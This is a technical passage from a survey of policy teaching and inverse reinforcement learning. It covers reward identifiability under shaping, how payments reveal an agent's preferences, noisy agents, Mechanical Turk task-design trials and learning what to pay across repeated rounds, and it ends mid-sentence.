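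### What one observed policy leaves open

Suppose the principal has made no offers and sees the agent's policy in every state. If a reward function R explains this policy, then so does each of these:

- a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything;
- any positive multiple of R, such as 2R;
- R plus the same constant c in every state;
- any shaped version of R.

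Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the shaped reward for moving from s to s′ as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra terms add up to

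[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything except the first Φ(s₀) cancels. An agent that starts in s₀ therefore loses Φ(s₀) whatever it does, and its best policy stays the same.

Adding a constant c is the special case where Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, points out that this is harmless only if the agent's choices don't affect how many steps it receives the constant for. The four-place walk from school ends at home, so the child's choices do affect its length. If we subtract 2 from the child's reward in all four places, going straight home is worth about −4.00 and staying in the park about −4.33, so the child now goes straight home to end the walk. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero in states where the process ends.

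A single optimal policy leaves much more open than these four ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues prove that we can choose any value Ψ(s) for each state and then build a reward function R′ around it, as long as

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is one of the agent's optimal actions. Here E is the average over next states. The other actions can fall short of Ψ(s) by any amount. The policy therefore shows which action the agent likes best in each state, but not by how much. A principal needs to know roughly how large these differences are, because its payments have to overcome them.

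### What offers can settle

Agents with rewards R and 2R behave identically without an offer, but their optimal policies can differ once the principal adds the same offer Δ to both rewards. In the two-fork example, an agent with gaps of 3 and 2 and an agent with gaps of 6 and 4 both choose their favourites when there is no offer. If the principal offers 5 at each fork, the first agent complies at both, while the second refuses at fork A. The principal can thus use offers to learn the scale of the reward in units of payment, which the car seller in Zhang and Parkes's example would need to know before choosing a discount.

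Offers can also rule out the all-zero reward. An agent with that reward would collect as much payment as possible, so an agent that turns down a payment of 5 at fork A must have a different reward. The all-zero reward remains possible only if every response so far also maximizes the payment collected.

### Why shaping survives every offer and does no harm

Adding an offer to a shaped reward gives the same result as adding the offer first and shaping the total:

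[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + Δ = [R + Δ] + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For every offer Δ, shaping therefore lowers all of the agent's action values in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The agent's best action and its margin over the others stay the same. The principal can never tell whether the agent's reward is R or a shaped version of it, but it doesn't need to, because any offer that works for one works for the other at the same cost.

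In policy teaching, the reward depends only on the state, which restricts the choice of Φ. The shaping term in each state has to be the same for every action, so the average potential of the next state can't depend on what the agent does. The changes to R that no offer can reveal are therefore

(I − γPa)Φ, where PaΦ is the same for every action a.

(The sign is reversed here, which makes no difference because Φ can be positive or negative.)

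If the principal had an unlimited budget, these would be the only changes to the reward that it could not detect. It could top up every state to the same total, which would make an agent with reward R indifferent between all policies. With the same top-ups, an agent with reward R + D would care only about D, and would be indifferent only if D had the form above, with Φ as the value function for D.

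In the four-place walk, we can set Φ to 1 in the park, on the road and at home, to 0.7 at school, and to 0 once the walk is over. This adds 0.3 to the child's reward in the park and on the road and 1 at home, and leaves the reward at school unchanged. So a child with rewards of 1 in the park, −0.5 on the road and 1.5 at home responds to every offer in the same way as a child with rewards of 1.3, −0.2 and 2.5. Both will walk straight home if the parents add slightly more than 3.98 there.

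The two-fork example has seven rewards: one for the start, one for each fork, and one for each of the four final states. PaΦ is the same for both actions only if Φ is equal at the two states the agent can choose between. An invisible change must therefore shift the rewards for the favourite and the target at a fork by the same amount, but it can change the rewards at the start and the forks freely. That makes five invisible directions, so the principal can learn only the gap between the favourite and the target at each fork. For example, an agent that values its favourite at fork A at 9 and the target at 3 responds like one that values them at 6 and 0. The logarithmic bound on rounds still depends on the total number of states, even though only the two gaps affect the agent's responses here.

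### Experiments that change the transitions

An experimenter could change where the agent's actions lead instead of what it earns. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how much a learner can find out this way and distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity, which covers the zero reward, rescaling and constant shifts, remains in every environment. Experimental ambiguity arises when the environments tried so far don't separate two reward functions, so a new environment may remove it.

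In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y. By moving the walls, the learner finds that the agent does value y, and prefers it to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

If the learner can set any transitions it likes, it can recover the reward in two stages:

1. It finds the agent's best and worst states with a knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates.
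2. In every other state s, it lets the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α, or to the best state otherwise. The α at which the agent switches shows where s lies between worst and best. The learner runs a binary search for this α in all the states at once.

This takes O(log(d/ε)) experiments for d states and an accuracy of ε, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. With an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 15 experiments for 16 states and about 27 for 1,000.

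At the end, the learner knows the reward up to a constant and a positive factor. A principal would still need the factor to tell whether five dollars is a lot to the agent. Payments and changes to the transitions therefore complement each other. The table assumes a process that never ends and a principal with a large enough budget to test the relevant differences.

| Ambiguity | After enough offers | After enough changes to the transitions |
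|---|---|---|
| All-zero reward | Disappears, unless the agent always acts as if only payments mattered | Remains |
| Positive rescaling | Disappears | Remains |
| Constant shift | Remains | Remains |
| Other shaping | Remains | Disappears |

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for a learner to control the transitions completely. For a learner with a limited list of environments, they propose choosing the one whose least informative response would rule out the largest volume of reward functions. This rule needs at most n ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of what the best possible method guarantees after n experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume. They tested it on ten-by-ten mazes with a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in five squares and 0 elsewhere. With only one maze to learn from, even the best of the many variants they tried left the estimated reward of some square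 off by more than 5.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) considers two cooperating agents who share a reward that only the second agent knows. The first agent commits to a policy, which determines the transitions the second agent faces. If the first agent can create any transitions this way, there is an environment in which a single best response from the second agent identifies the reward up to positive rescaling and constant shifts.

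Each response gives only inequalities, but several inequalities together can determine a single point. For example, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and −x − y ≥ 0 are all true only when x = y = 0. In the ideal environment, the inequalities from the responses determine the true reward in a similar way.

Finding this environment generally requires already knowing the reward, so the result is more useful for checking a guess. The learner can build the environment that would be ideal if the guess were right and see whether the agent's response confirms it.

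### What agents reveal when they choose at random

The sharpest identifiability theorems concern an agent that has some chance of taking any action but takes better ones more often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, model such an agent by adding a bonus to its reward for varying its choices, equal to λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. This agent reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the best action, because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

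If the learner knows λ and the exact probabilities π(a|s), the reward functions that explain the policy are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. This v is the agent's value function, and changing it amounts to shaping the reward. With 16 states and 5 actions there are 80 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 64 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 16 unknowns remain, one for each state.

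A principal facing such an agent could therefore predict its response to any offer without making one, because shaping doesn't affect how an agent responds to offers. In practice, the principal would have to estimate the probabilities from limited data and would rarely know λ.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same result to 2002 economics work by Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to infinite sets of states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely in places the agent has no chance of reaching.

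Cao and colleagues also show that the learner can remove the shaping ambiguity by observing behaviour under the same reward in two environments with sufficiently different transitions or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" means. If shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward function, the learner can't distinguish that function from the original reward. If every such function differs from the original only by a constant, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant.

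Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this condition into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place the matrix I − γ₁Pa for the first environment next to I − γ₂Pa for the second, then stack the results for all actions. The two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the test requires.

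The test always fails if the state includes something that changes independently of the agent and of everything else in the state, such as the weather. An agent may value sunshine, but a reward for sunshine raises the value of every policy equally, so the agent's behavior will not reveal it in any number of environments. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the firm's productivity partly depended on random shocks, and the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues could recover the reward exactly only by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, existing capital and new investment.

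Some recent papers try to recover less than the exact reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to pick one of the reward functions that fit, and proves how accurately a learner can estimate it from limited data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that reproduces a follower's best responses to a leader. Such a function is close to what a principal needs, but data from one fixed pair of policies may not be enough to find it.

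### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues propose that ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a particular use if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in that use. Ambiguity from shaping meets this criterion when the principal chooses payments for the environment in which it learned about the agent, but can fail to meet it when the transitions change.

Suppose a principal has found that the offer (7.5, 2.5) works for an agent with gaps of 6 and 2 in the two-fork example. Until now, chance has decided which fork the agent reaches, but from now on the agent can choose. The principal wants it to go to fork A and take the target there. The earlier responses fit both of these agents:

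| | Favourite at A | Target at A | Favourite at B | Target at B | Choice under the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Target at A, worth 7.5 |
| Second agent | 6 | 0 | 12 | 10 | Target at B, worth 12.5 |

The offer fails for the second agent. It induces the right behaviour in the first, but its discounted cost is 0.81 × 7.5, or about 6.08 per episode, which exceeds the budget of 4.05. The principal could not have distinguished the two agents with any offer in the old environment.

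Cao and colleagues link this problem to a 1976 warning by the economist Robert Lucas. People adjust their decision rules when policy changes, so a model of past behaviour may not predict what they will do under a new policy.

The problem is worse if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and the data show only that its average reward is 1. The two rewards could be 1 and 1, or 102 and −100. If the probabilities change so that the action always leads to the first place, its average reward could be 1 or 102. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, reward functions that fit the old data can give any average reward. This result doesn't apply to policy teaching, because rewards there depend only on the current state.

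A learner may be able to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without knowing the agent's exact reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if observing the agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about its reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The learner could never recover the whole reward, because the agent can't influence the wind. But after seeing behaviour under four wind patterns, the learner could find the best policy for any other pattern. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related guarantee for environments with linearly independent transition matrices.

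Kleine Buening and colleagues choose environments by the learner's expected loss, so their method doesn't waste demonstrations on states that no good policy visits. Once the expected loss is zero in every available environment, optimizing the average of the remaining reward functions gives an optimal policy in each environment.

A small budget creates another kind of ambiguity. In the two-fork example, the payments at the two targets can total at most 10, so an agent with gaps of 12 and 1 and an agent with gaps of 30 and 1 will both refuse at fork A whatever the principal offers. The ambiguity doesn't matter while the principal can't afford to teach either agent. But if its budget doubles, it could teach the first agent and not the second, and it can't tell from the old responses which one it has.

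The principal's model of the states may also leave something out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can then reflect the agent's beliefs and constraints as well as its preferences. For example, a child might avoid a street because of a dog that the parents don't know about. The parents would conclude that the child dislikes the street itself, and might keep paying for a detour after the dog has gone.

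### When the model of the agent is wrong

If the principal is wrong about how the agent plans, it can rule out the agent's actual reward and give up on a task it could have achieved.

Suppose the child on the four-place walk is less patient than the parents think, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.7. The child's rewards are again 1 in the park, −0.5 on the road and 1.5 at home. The parents know the last two and have a budget of 2.

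1. The parents offer 1.4 for reaching home. The child still goes to the park and stays there, but would now go home if put on the road, because home is worth 2.9 and staying in the park only 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. The parents think that staying in the park is worth R(park)/0.3, so they infer that R(park) is at most 0.87. They have now ruled out its actual value, 1.
2. They offer 3.4, which would be enough for any value up to 0.87. But the child values the park at 2 and the road home at 1.95, and goes to the park again. The parents infer that R(park) is at least 0.879, which contradicts the first response. The consistent set is empty, so the loop reports failure.

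An offer of 3.6 would have worked, at a discounted cost of about 1.76 by the parents' own calculation.

In this case, the parents could have noticed their mistake. The two responses contradict each other whatever the budget is, which can't happen if the assumptions are right, because the agent's actual reward satisfies all the IRL constraints. So when the consistent set becomes empty, the principal should check whether the IRL constraints and the limit Rmax alone still have a solution. If they don't, at least one of the principal's assumptions is false, and the empty set doesn't show that the task is impossible. The published loop reports failure either way. The check won't catch every error, because a wrong model can also fit the data.

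Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that knows nothing about how the agent plans. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. A child who always goes to the park may love the park and plan well, hate the park and always choose the worst option, or not care and go there out of habit.

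Observing the child in more environments doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The habit explanation takes hardly more than a description of the policy, so it is among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the program, so "loves the park and plans well" is about as simple as "hates the park and plans perversely".

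One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the agent's reward or planning that it can't get from observation.

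A principal in policy teaching already has one such assumption, which is that payments add to the agent's reward. This separates some of the explanations that observation alone can't. Let p be a planner and −p its reverse, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Without an offer, an agent with planner p and reward R behaves exactly like one with planner −p and reward −R. But if the second agent receives an offer Δ, its policy is

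−p(−R + Δ) = p(R − Δ),

so it reacts to payments as the first agent would react to fines. In the two-fork example with gaps of 6 and 2, the first agent complies at both forks when offered (7.5, 2.5), and the second refuses at both. An agent that acts purely out of habit would ignore the offer.

Payments don't solve the problem completely. If the agent's planner can be any rule at all, it can vary from offer to offer, and then any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the recorded responses. The principal therefore has to assume that the agent plans in a similar way from one offer to the next.

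A principal that only wants the agent to follow the target policy can see whether it does. A wrong model of the reward may slow the principal down or make it give up too early, but it can't make a failed offer look successful. Parents who also want to know whether their child is happy with the arrangement need to learn the reward itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without any assumptions about how the child plans, no policy chosen on the child's behalf can guarantee regret below half of the worst possible.

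## Learning from partial and noisy behaviour

The elicitation loop assumes that the principal sees what the agent would do in every state. In the four-place walk, the child never reaches the road, but the parents know that their child would turn back to the park from there. Real parents would see only the route the child takes, and the child might sometimes take it by mistake.

In 2009, Zhang and colleagues extended the loop to partial observations and to target policies that cover only some states. The constraints for both cases follow from the optimality conditions that the original loop uses.

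### Seeing only the agent's route

If the agent never visits a state, the principal learns nothing directly about what it would choose there. That choice still matters, because the agent's route has to be better than any route through the unvisited state. One way to allow for this is to add an unknown number Ψ(s) for each state and require

Ψ(s) ≥ R(s) + Δ̂(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) Ψ(s′) for every state s and action a,

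with equality when s is a state the agent visited and a is what it did there. The inequalities make Ψ(s) at least as large as the value of any policy from s. If the principal sees the agent's action in every state it can reach, the equalities make Ψ equal to the value of the observed behaviour in those states. Together, they mean that no other policy is better.

These conditions are linear in R and Ψ, so the rewards that fit still form a convex set that a linear program can search. But the set is larger than before. Suppose the parents know that the child's reward is −0.5 on the road and 1.5 at home. From the route alone, they can infer only that each step in the park is worth at least 0.17 to the child, compared with 0.45 from the full policy. When they offer 4 for reaching home and the child still stays in the park, they can infer the same lower limit from the route as from the full policy,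 about 1.01, but no upper limit, because that came from what the child would do on the road.

The loop keeps its main guarantees in this case. If the agent departs from the target in a state it visits, its action there rules out the guess and the whole cube of rewards around it, so the loop ends after finitely many rounds. The repaired centroid argument still works because the set is convex. If the agent follows the target everywhere it goes, the principal can't confirm what it would do elsewhere, but neither the agent's behaviour from the start state nor its cost depends on that.

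The principal loses more if it sees only part of the route. Suppose a child turns left, towards an arcade and a bakery, and disappears from view. The right turn leads to a library that the child values at 5. The parents can infer that the arcade or the bakery is worth at least 5, but not which. Arcade and bakery values of (8, 0) and (0, 8) both fit, but their midpoint, (4, 4), does not. The set of possible values is therefore no longer convex, so the centroid bound fails, although each visible departure from the target still rules out a cube of values.

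The principal may also miss part of the agent's behaviour by chance. In the two-fork example, each episode shows the agent's choice at only one fork, so the principal needs eight episodes to have a 99% chance of seeing both. If it stops after one, it may see the agent comply at fork B and wrongly conclude that the teaching has fully succeeded.

When the principal has only sampled routes, Zhang and Parkes suggest approximating the agent's reward with a linear function, as Ng and Russell did. The principal assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as distance from home, and estimates the weights. It can then infer something about unvisited states from behaviour in visited ones, but the inference will be poor if the features are poorly chosen.

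### Targets that cover only some states

A principal that cares about only some of the agent's choices can drop the conditions on the others, which can make an impossible task possible. For example, no payments for states can make an agent strictly prefer to stay in whichever of two states it is in, but the principal can get it to stay in the first by making that state more rewarding than the second. In the two-fork example, an agent with gaps of 9 and 4 is too expensive to teach at both forks, but a payment of 9.5 at fork A is enough if the principal doesn't care about fork B.

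A partial target still gives a linear program if it covers every state that the agent would reach by following it. The principal applies the conditions on Ψ to R + Δ, with equality for the target actions. In the covered states, Ψ(s) must exceed the right-hand side by at least ε for every other action. States outside the target need only the plain inequalities. An empty consistent set still proves that no admissible offer can induce the partial target with margin ε.

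If the target policy takes the agent through uncovered states, the principal has to consider what the agent would do in them. The agent's choices there may depend on its reward, and the candidate rewards may form a union of convex sets, as in value-based policy teaching. The principal can search each set separately, but the number of sets may grow exponentially with the number of uncovered states.

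### What one mistake can do

Noise is a more serious problem for the loop than missing observations, because a mistaken action gives the principal a false constraint. For example, the agent with gaps of 6 and 2 should refuse the offer (5, 5) at fork A and accept it at fork B. If it mistakenly chooses its favourite at B as well, the principal infers that both gaps are at least 5. The consistent set is then empty, and the loop reports that the task is impossible, although the next offer, (7.5, 2.5), would have worked.

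Sometimes the loop recovers by luck. Suppose the agent responds correctly to (5, 5) but makes a mistake at fork A when it receives (7.5, 2.5). The principal rules out the true gap of 6, and its next two offers give too little at B. The third, about (7.81, 2.19), succeeds because it gives more than necessary at A and still leaves enough for B.

Over many observations, the principal will probably see at least one mistake even if the agent rarely errs. If the agent errs independently in 1% of its choices, and the principal observes its choices in 16 states in each of ten rounds, the chance that the principal sees no mistakes is only about 20%. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is about 0.03%.

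An agent may also choose badly because it is still finding out what it likes. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for several agents playing a repeated game.

### Reweighting rewards instead of deleting them

Zhang acknowledges that elicitation may in general need a probabilistic form, where the principal updates its beliefs and may never completely rule out a reward function. The principal starts with a prior p(R), which says how plausible it finds each reward function before seeing any responses. It also needs a model of the agent's mistakes. A common choice is the softmax rule:

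P(a | s, R, Δ) = exp(ρQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ρQ(s, b)), summed over all actions b.

Here Q is the optimal action value for an agent with reward R + Δ, and ρ is the rationality coefficient. At ρ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as ρ grows it almost always chooses the best action. For positive ρ, the more value a mistake loses, the less likely the agent is to make it.

After seeing actions a₁, a₂, … in states s₁, s₂, … under offers Δ₁, Δ₂, …, the principal's new belief, called the posterior, is

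p(R | responses) ∝ p(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R, Δ₁) × P(a₂ | s₂, R, Δ₂) × …,

where ∝ means that the principal rescales the results to add up to 1. A response that fits a reward function badly makes that function less probable but doesn't eliminate it.

Consider a single fork without discounting, where the agent's gap g is either 2 or 6 and the principal finds both equally likely. If the principal offers d for the target, the agent complies with probability

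1 / (1 + exp(−ρ(d − g))).

Let ρ be 0.5 and the offer 5. An agent with a gap of 2 complies 82% of the time, and one with a gap of 6 complies 38% of the time. If the agent refuses, the principal multiplies each gap's prior probability of 0.5 by its chance of refusal, which gives 0.091 for a gap of 2 and 0.311 for a gap of 6. Dividing each product by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 23% and 77%.

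| | Gap of 2 | Gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any response | 50% | 50% |
| After one refusal | 23% | 77% |
| After two refusals | 8% | 92% |
| After one refusal and one compliance | 39% | 61% |

The original loop would delete the gap of 2 after the first refusal. If the agent then complied with the same offer, the loop would also delete the gap of 6, leaving no candidates.

A principal that does not know ρ can estimate it from the agent's responses to offers. Without an offer, an agent with ρ = 0.5 and a gap of 6 behaves like one with ρ = 1 and a gap of 3, since only the product matters, but the two respond differently to payments. If an agent complies 38% of the time when offered 5 and 62% of the time when offered 7, the formula gives ρ = 0.5 and a gap of 6. This method requires many repetitions of each offer and assumes that the softmax rule describes the agent well. If the agent makes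 the same mistake every time, the principal will treat the mistake as a preference.

### When to stop and when to give up

With a noisy agent, the principal can't stop the first time it sees the target policy, because the agent may have followed it by accident. It also can't expect perfect compliance, so it should aim for a compliance rate, such as 80%, and stop when it is, say, 95% sure that an offer achieves that rate.

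In the single-fork example, an offer of 5 achieves 80% compliance if the gap is 2 but not if it is 6. Four compliances in a row would raise the probability of a gap of 2 from 50% to 96%, so the principal could stop. An agent with a gap of 6 would also comply four times in a row about 2% of the time.

Higher compliance rates cost more. If the gap is 6, a payment just above 6 makes the target the agent's best choice, but a noisy agent will comply only about half the time. With ρ = 0.5, the principal has to pay about 8.8 for 80% compliance and 11.9 for 95%. A budget that would be enough for an agent that never errs can therefore be too small for a noisy one.

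The principal also can no longer prove that the goal is impossible, since the posterior never falls to exactly zero for a reward function that the prior allows. It can instead give up when it is nearly sure that no admissible offer would reach the compliance rate. If it can pay at most 5 at the fork, four refusals in a row make it more than 99% sure that the gap is 6 and the goal is unreachable. About one in 900 agents with a gap of 2 would refuse four times in a row, and the principal would wrongly give up on them. These figures depend on the prior and on ρ, so a principal with a poor model can be confident in a wrong conclusion.

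### Image labelling on Mechanical Turk

In 2010, the Harvard researchers tried some of these ideas on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks, usually for a few cents each. They redesigned tasks for a changing pool of workers rather than teaching one agent a policy, and they fitted models that predicted the workers' output directly, without inferring anyone's reward function.

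*Automatic Task Design on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Huang, 2010) gives reasons for not using the original loop. Linear programs and Markov decision processes may describe Mechanical Turk workers poorly, and a better model may have no equivalent of the IRL constraints. Activity on the site also varies from day to day, so the constraints would have to be probabilistic or include extra variables that allow some violation.

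In *Toward Automatic Task Design*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2010) asked workers to label images. The researchers could vary the reward for each task, the number of images in it and the number of labels per image. Five workers did each task. The researchers counted the distinct labels and, separately, those that matched a reference set from an online labelling game.

They first tried 38 designs over three weeks in February, paying between 1 and 10 cents per task, and fitted a formula for each measure:

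- distinct labels per worker per task = 0.84 × images × labels per image;
- matching labels per worker per task = 0.72 × images × log(labels per image + 1).

Each formula explained about 96% of the variation in designs left out of the fitting. The logarithm means that asking for more labels per image has diminishing returns, probably because the reference set has a limited number of labels for each image.

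The researchers then used the formulas to find the best designs for a budget of $5, including Amazon's fees. They held the pay per label fixed so that the optimised designs couldn't win by paying workers less. The baselines followed common practice on the site. The researchers posted each design five times. The predicted gains in the table come from the two formulas.

| Goal | Pay per label | Baseline task | Optimised task | Predicted gain per dollar | Actual gain per dollar |
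|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct labels | ⅓ cent | 3 labels for 1 image | 2 labels for each of 9 images | 36% | 38% |
| Distinct labels | 1 cent | 4 labels for 1 image | 1 label for each of 10 images | 2% | 33% |
| Matching labels | ⅓ cent | 3 labels for 1 image | 1 label for each of 9 images | 93% | 71% |
| Matching labels | 1 cent | 4 labels for 1 image | 1 label for each of 10 images | 76% | 60% |

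Every optimised design beat its baseline, but not always for the reason in the model. Amazon charged at least half a cent each time a worker did a task, so larger tasks saved on fees. At the lower rate of pay, this let the researchers request 1,350 labels instead of 990, which accounts for almost all of the gain in distinct labels. At the higher rate, they could request only 10 more labels (450 instead of 440), yet the number of distinct labels rose by a third. The formula tended to predict too few distinct labels for designs that asked for only one or two per image. In the optimised design, workers seem to have supplied about 1.16 distinct words per label requested. The researchers split longer labels into single words, so some of the gain may come from workers writing phrases.

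Timing also weakens the comparison, because the researchers first posted the baselines in late March and the optimised designs in late April, and the pool of workers may have changed in between. However, when they posted one design 24 times over eight days, the number of distinct labels varied by only about 7% and the number of matching labels by about 10%. That variation is too small to explain gains of 33% to 71%, unless the pool changed much more over the month than over those eight days.

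Completion time was much harder to predict. The same design took from 52 minutes to more than eight and a half hours. A model based on pay and the time of posting explained 79% of the variation in completion times across designs, but its predictions were wrong by 2.7 hours on average. Huang and colleagues therefore left speed out of the optimisation. Such unpredictable times would be a problem for a principal that needs to know how long to wait before judging an offer.

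The trial also did not include adaptive elicitation. The researchers chose all 38 training designs by hand, fitted the models once and then optimised, so the results show that learning from behaviour can improve a design, but not that it can do so in few rounds.

### Sorting with paid workers

Zhang later tested adaptive learning on a sorting problem, using human answers but simulating the elicitation. The goal was to arrange grey tiles from light to dark using quicksort, which picks one item as a pivot, divides the others into those that belong before and after it, and repeats this within each group. People compared pairs of tiles and chose each pivot by picking the middle one of three tiles. The system had to decide how many people to ask at each stage, since a majority vote is more reliable than one answer but costs more.

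Mechanical Turk workers gave ten answers to each of 100 comparison questions and 100 pivot questions, for 1 cent per answer. They got 26% of comparisons wrong when the tiles were one shade apart, 13% at two shades, 6% at three and 0.3% at five or more. Zhang used these frequencies to simulate further answers, so the workers did not respond to the system's choices.

The system kept a probability distribution over the workers' accuracy at each kind of question. For comparisons, it started with counts of 4 right answers and 1 wrong, giving an expected accuracy of 80%. If three of the next five answers were right, the counts became 7 and 3, and the expected accuracy fell to 70%. No batch of answers could completely rule out any accuracy between 0 and 1.

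To choose what to ask next, the system calculated the value of information:

Σ Pr(o) [v(A_o | o) − v(A | o)], summed over the possible outcomes o.

Here A is the best workflow under current beliefs, A_o is the best workflow after seeing outcome o, and v is the expected quality of the sorted list. A question is valuable only if its answer might change the choice of workflow. One answer rarely changes that choice, so the system considered batches of five questions. A principal could score offers in the same way.

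Zhang compared the value-of-information rule with one that always tested the kind of question the system had tried least. Each run sorted 20 tiles with a budget of 250 answers, and he averaged the results over 50 runs. The value-of-information rule led to a better workflow at about 90% of the points during learning. The best workflow it found left an average of 3.45 of the 190 pairs of tiles in the wrong order. It generally asked more people at later stages, when the remaining tiles were closer in shade and mistakes were more likely.

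The system chose a slightly worse workflow when it was given the exact error rates, with 3.60 pairs in the wrong order, because its search method fixed early on how many people would choose each pivot and never changed that number. The simulation drew every answer from the same fixed error rates, so it could not test how well the rule would work with workers who tire, improve with practice or leave.

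## Learning what to pay in repeated choices and in games

The elicitation loop stops as soon as an offer works, even if a smaller one would have been enough, and the number of rounds doesn't measure the resulting overpayment. For the agent with gaps of 6 and 2 in the two-fork example, the principal overpays by about 0.81 per episode, or 810 over 1,000 episodes.

Later work therefore counts regret, the principal's total loss compared with having made the best offer from the start. Let θ_a be the principal's average benefit when the agent takes action a, and let π*_a be the smallest payment that gets the agent to take it. Over T rounds, the regret is

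T × max over a of (θ_a − π*_a) − (total benefit − total payments).

Regret includes the benefit the principal misses when the agent refuses an offer and any excess payment when the agent accepts one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Most of this work covers one-step choices, where the agent picks one of K actions each round and its choice doesn't affect its options in the next. The principal's problem is then a version of the multi-armed bandit, the standard model of a gambler who learns which of several slot machines pays best by playing them.

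### Finding the smallest sufficient payment

If the agent values action a at s_a, the smallest sufficient payment is

π*_a = (the largest s of any action) − s_a.

The agent takes action a if the principal pays more than a threshold and refuses if it pays less. The principal can therefore find the threshold by bisection, offering the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

Suppose the principal knows that the agent's gap at a single fork is between 0 and 10, and the gap is actually 6. If the principal always offers the midpoint of the remaining range, the agent refuses 5, accepts 7.5, accepts 6.25 and refuses 5.63. Each response halves the range, so after ten offers the principal knows the gap is between 5.996 and 6.006. In general, the principal needs about log₂(range/precision) offers, and each additional offer halves the error.

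Offering slightly too little costs the principal far more than offering slightly too much. If compliance is worth 8 to the principal and the agent complies only when paid more than 6, the principal can keep almost 2 per round. Offering 6.01 loses about 0.01 of that per round, while offering 5.99 loses all of it. One refusal costs as much as 200 rounds of overpaying by 0.01, so once the principal stops searching, it should offer the top of the remaining range.

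The principal can use the same comparison to decide when to stop searching. If the remaining range has width w, the agent is equally likely to accept or refuse an offer at its midpoint. Acceptance saves w/2 in each of the T remaining rounds, and a refusal costs about 2. Ignoring later offers, the principal should make another test offer only if T × w/2 > 2, or w > 4/T. With 1,000 rounds left, the principal should stop at a width of about 0.004, which it reaches two offers after the first ten.

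### Planning for refusals

Bisection ignores how many rounds remain and which thresholds are most likely. In *Incentive Decision Processes*, Sashank Reddi and Emma Brunskill account for both. Their principal starts with a probability for each possible threshold and minimises its total expected cost over a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 5 or 6, and compliance is again worth 8. If the principal pays 6 in every one of H rounds, it keeps 2H. If it tries 5 first, it keeps 3H when the agent accepts and 2(H − 1) when the agent refuses, an average of 2.5H − 1. Trying the lower payment is therefore better if there are more than two rounds. (These figures ignore the tiny extra amount that breaks ties.)

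For longer lists of payments, the principal can work backwards from the last round. Let the possible payments be δ₁ < δ₂ < … < δ_K, and suppose it knows that the threshold is between δ_i and δ_j. Its lowest expected cost with h rounds left is

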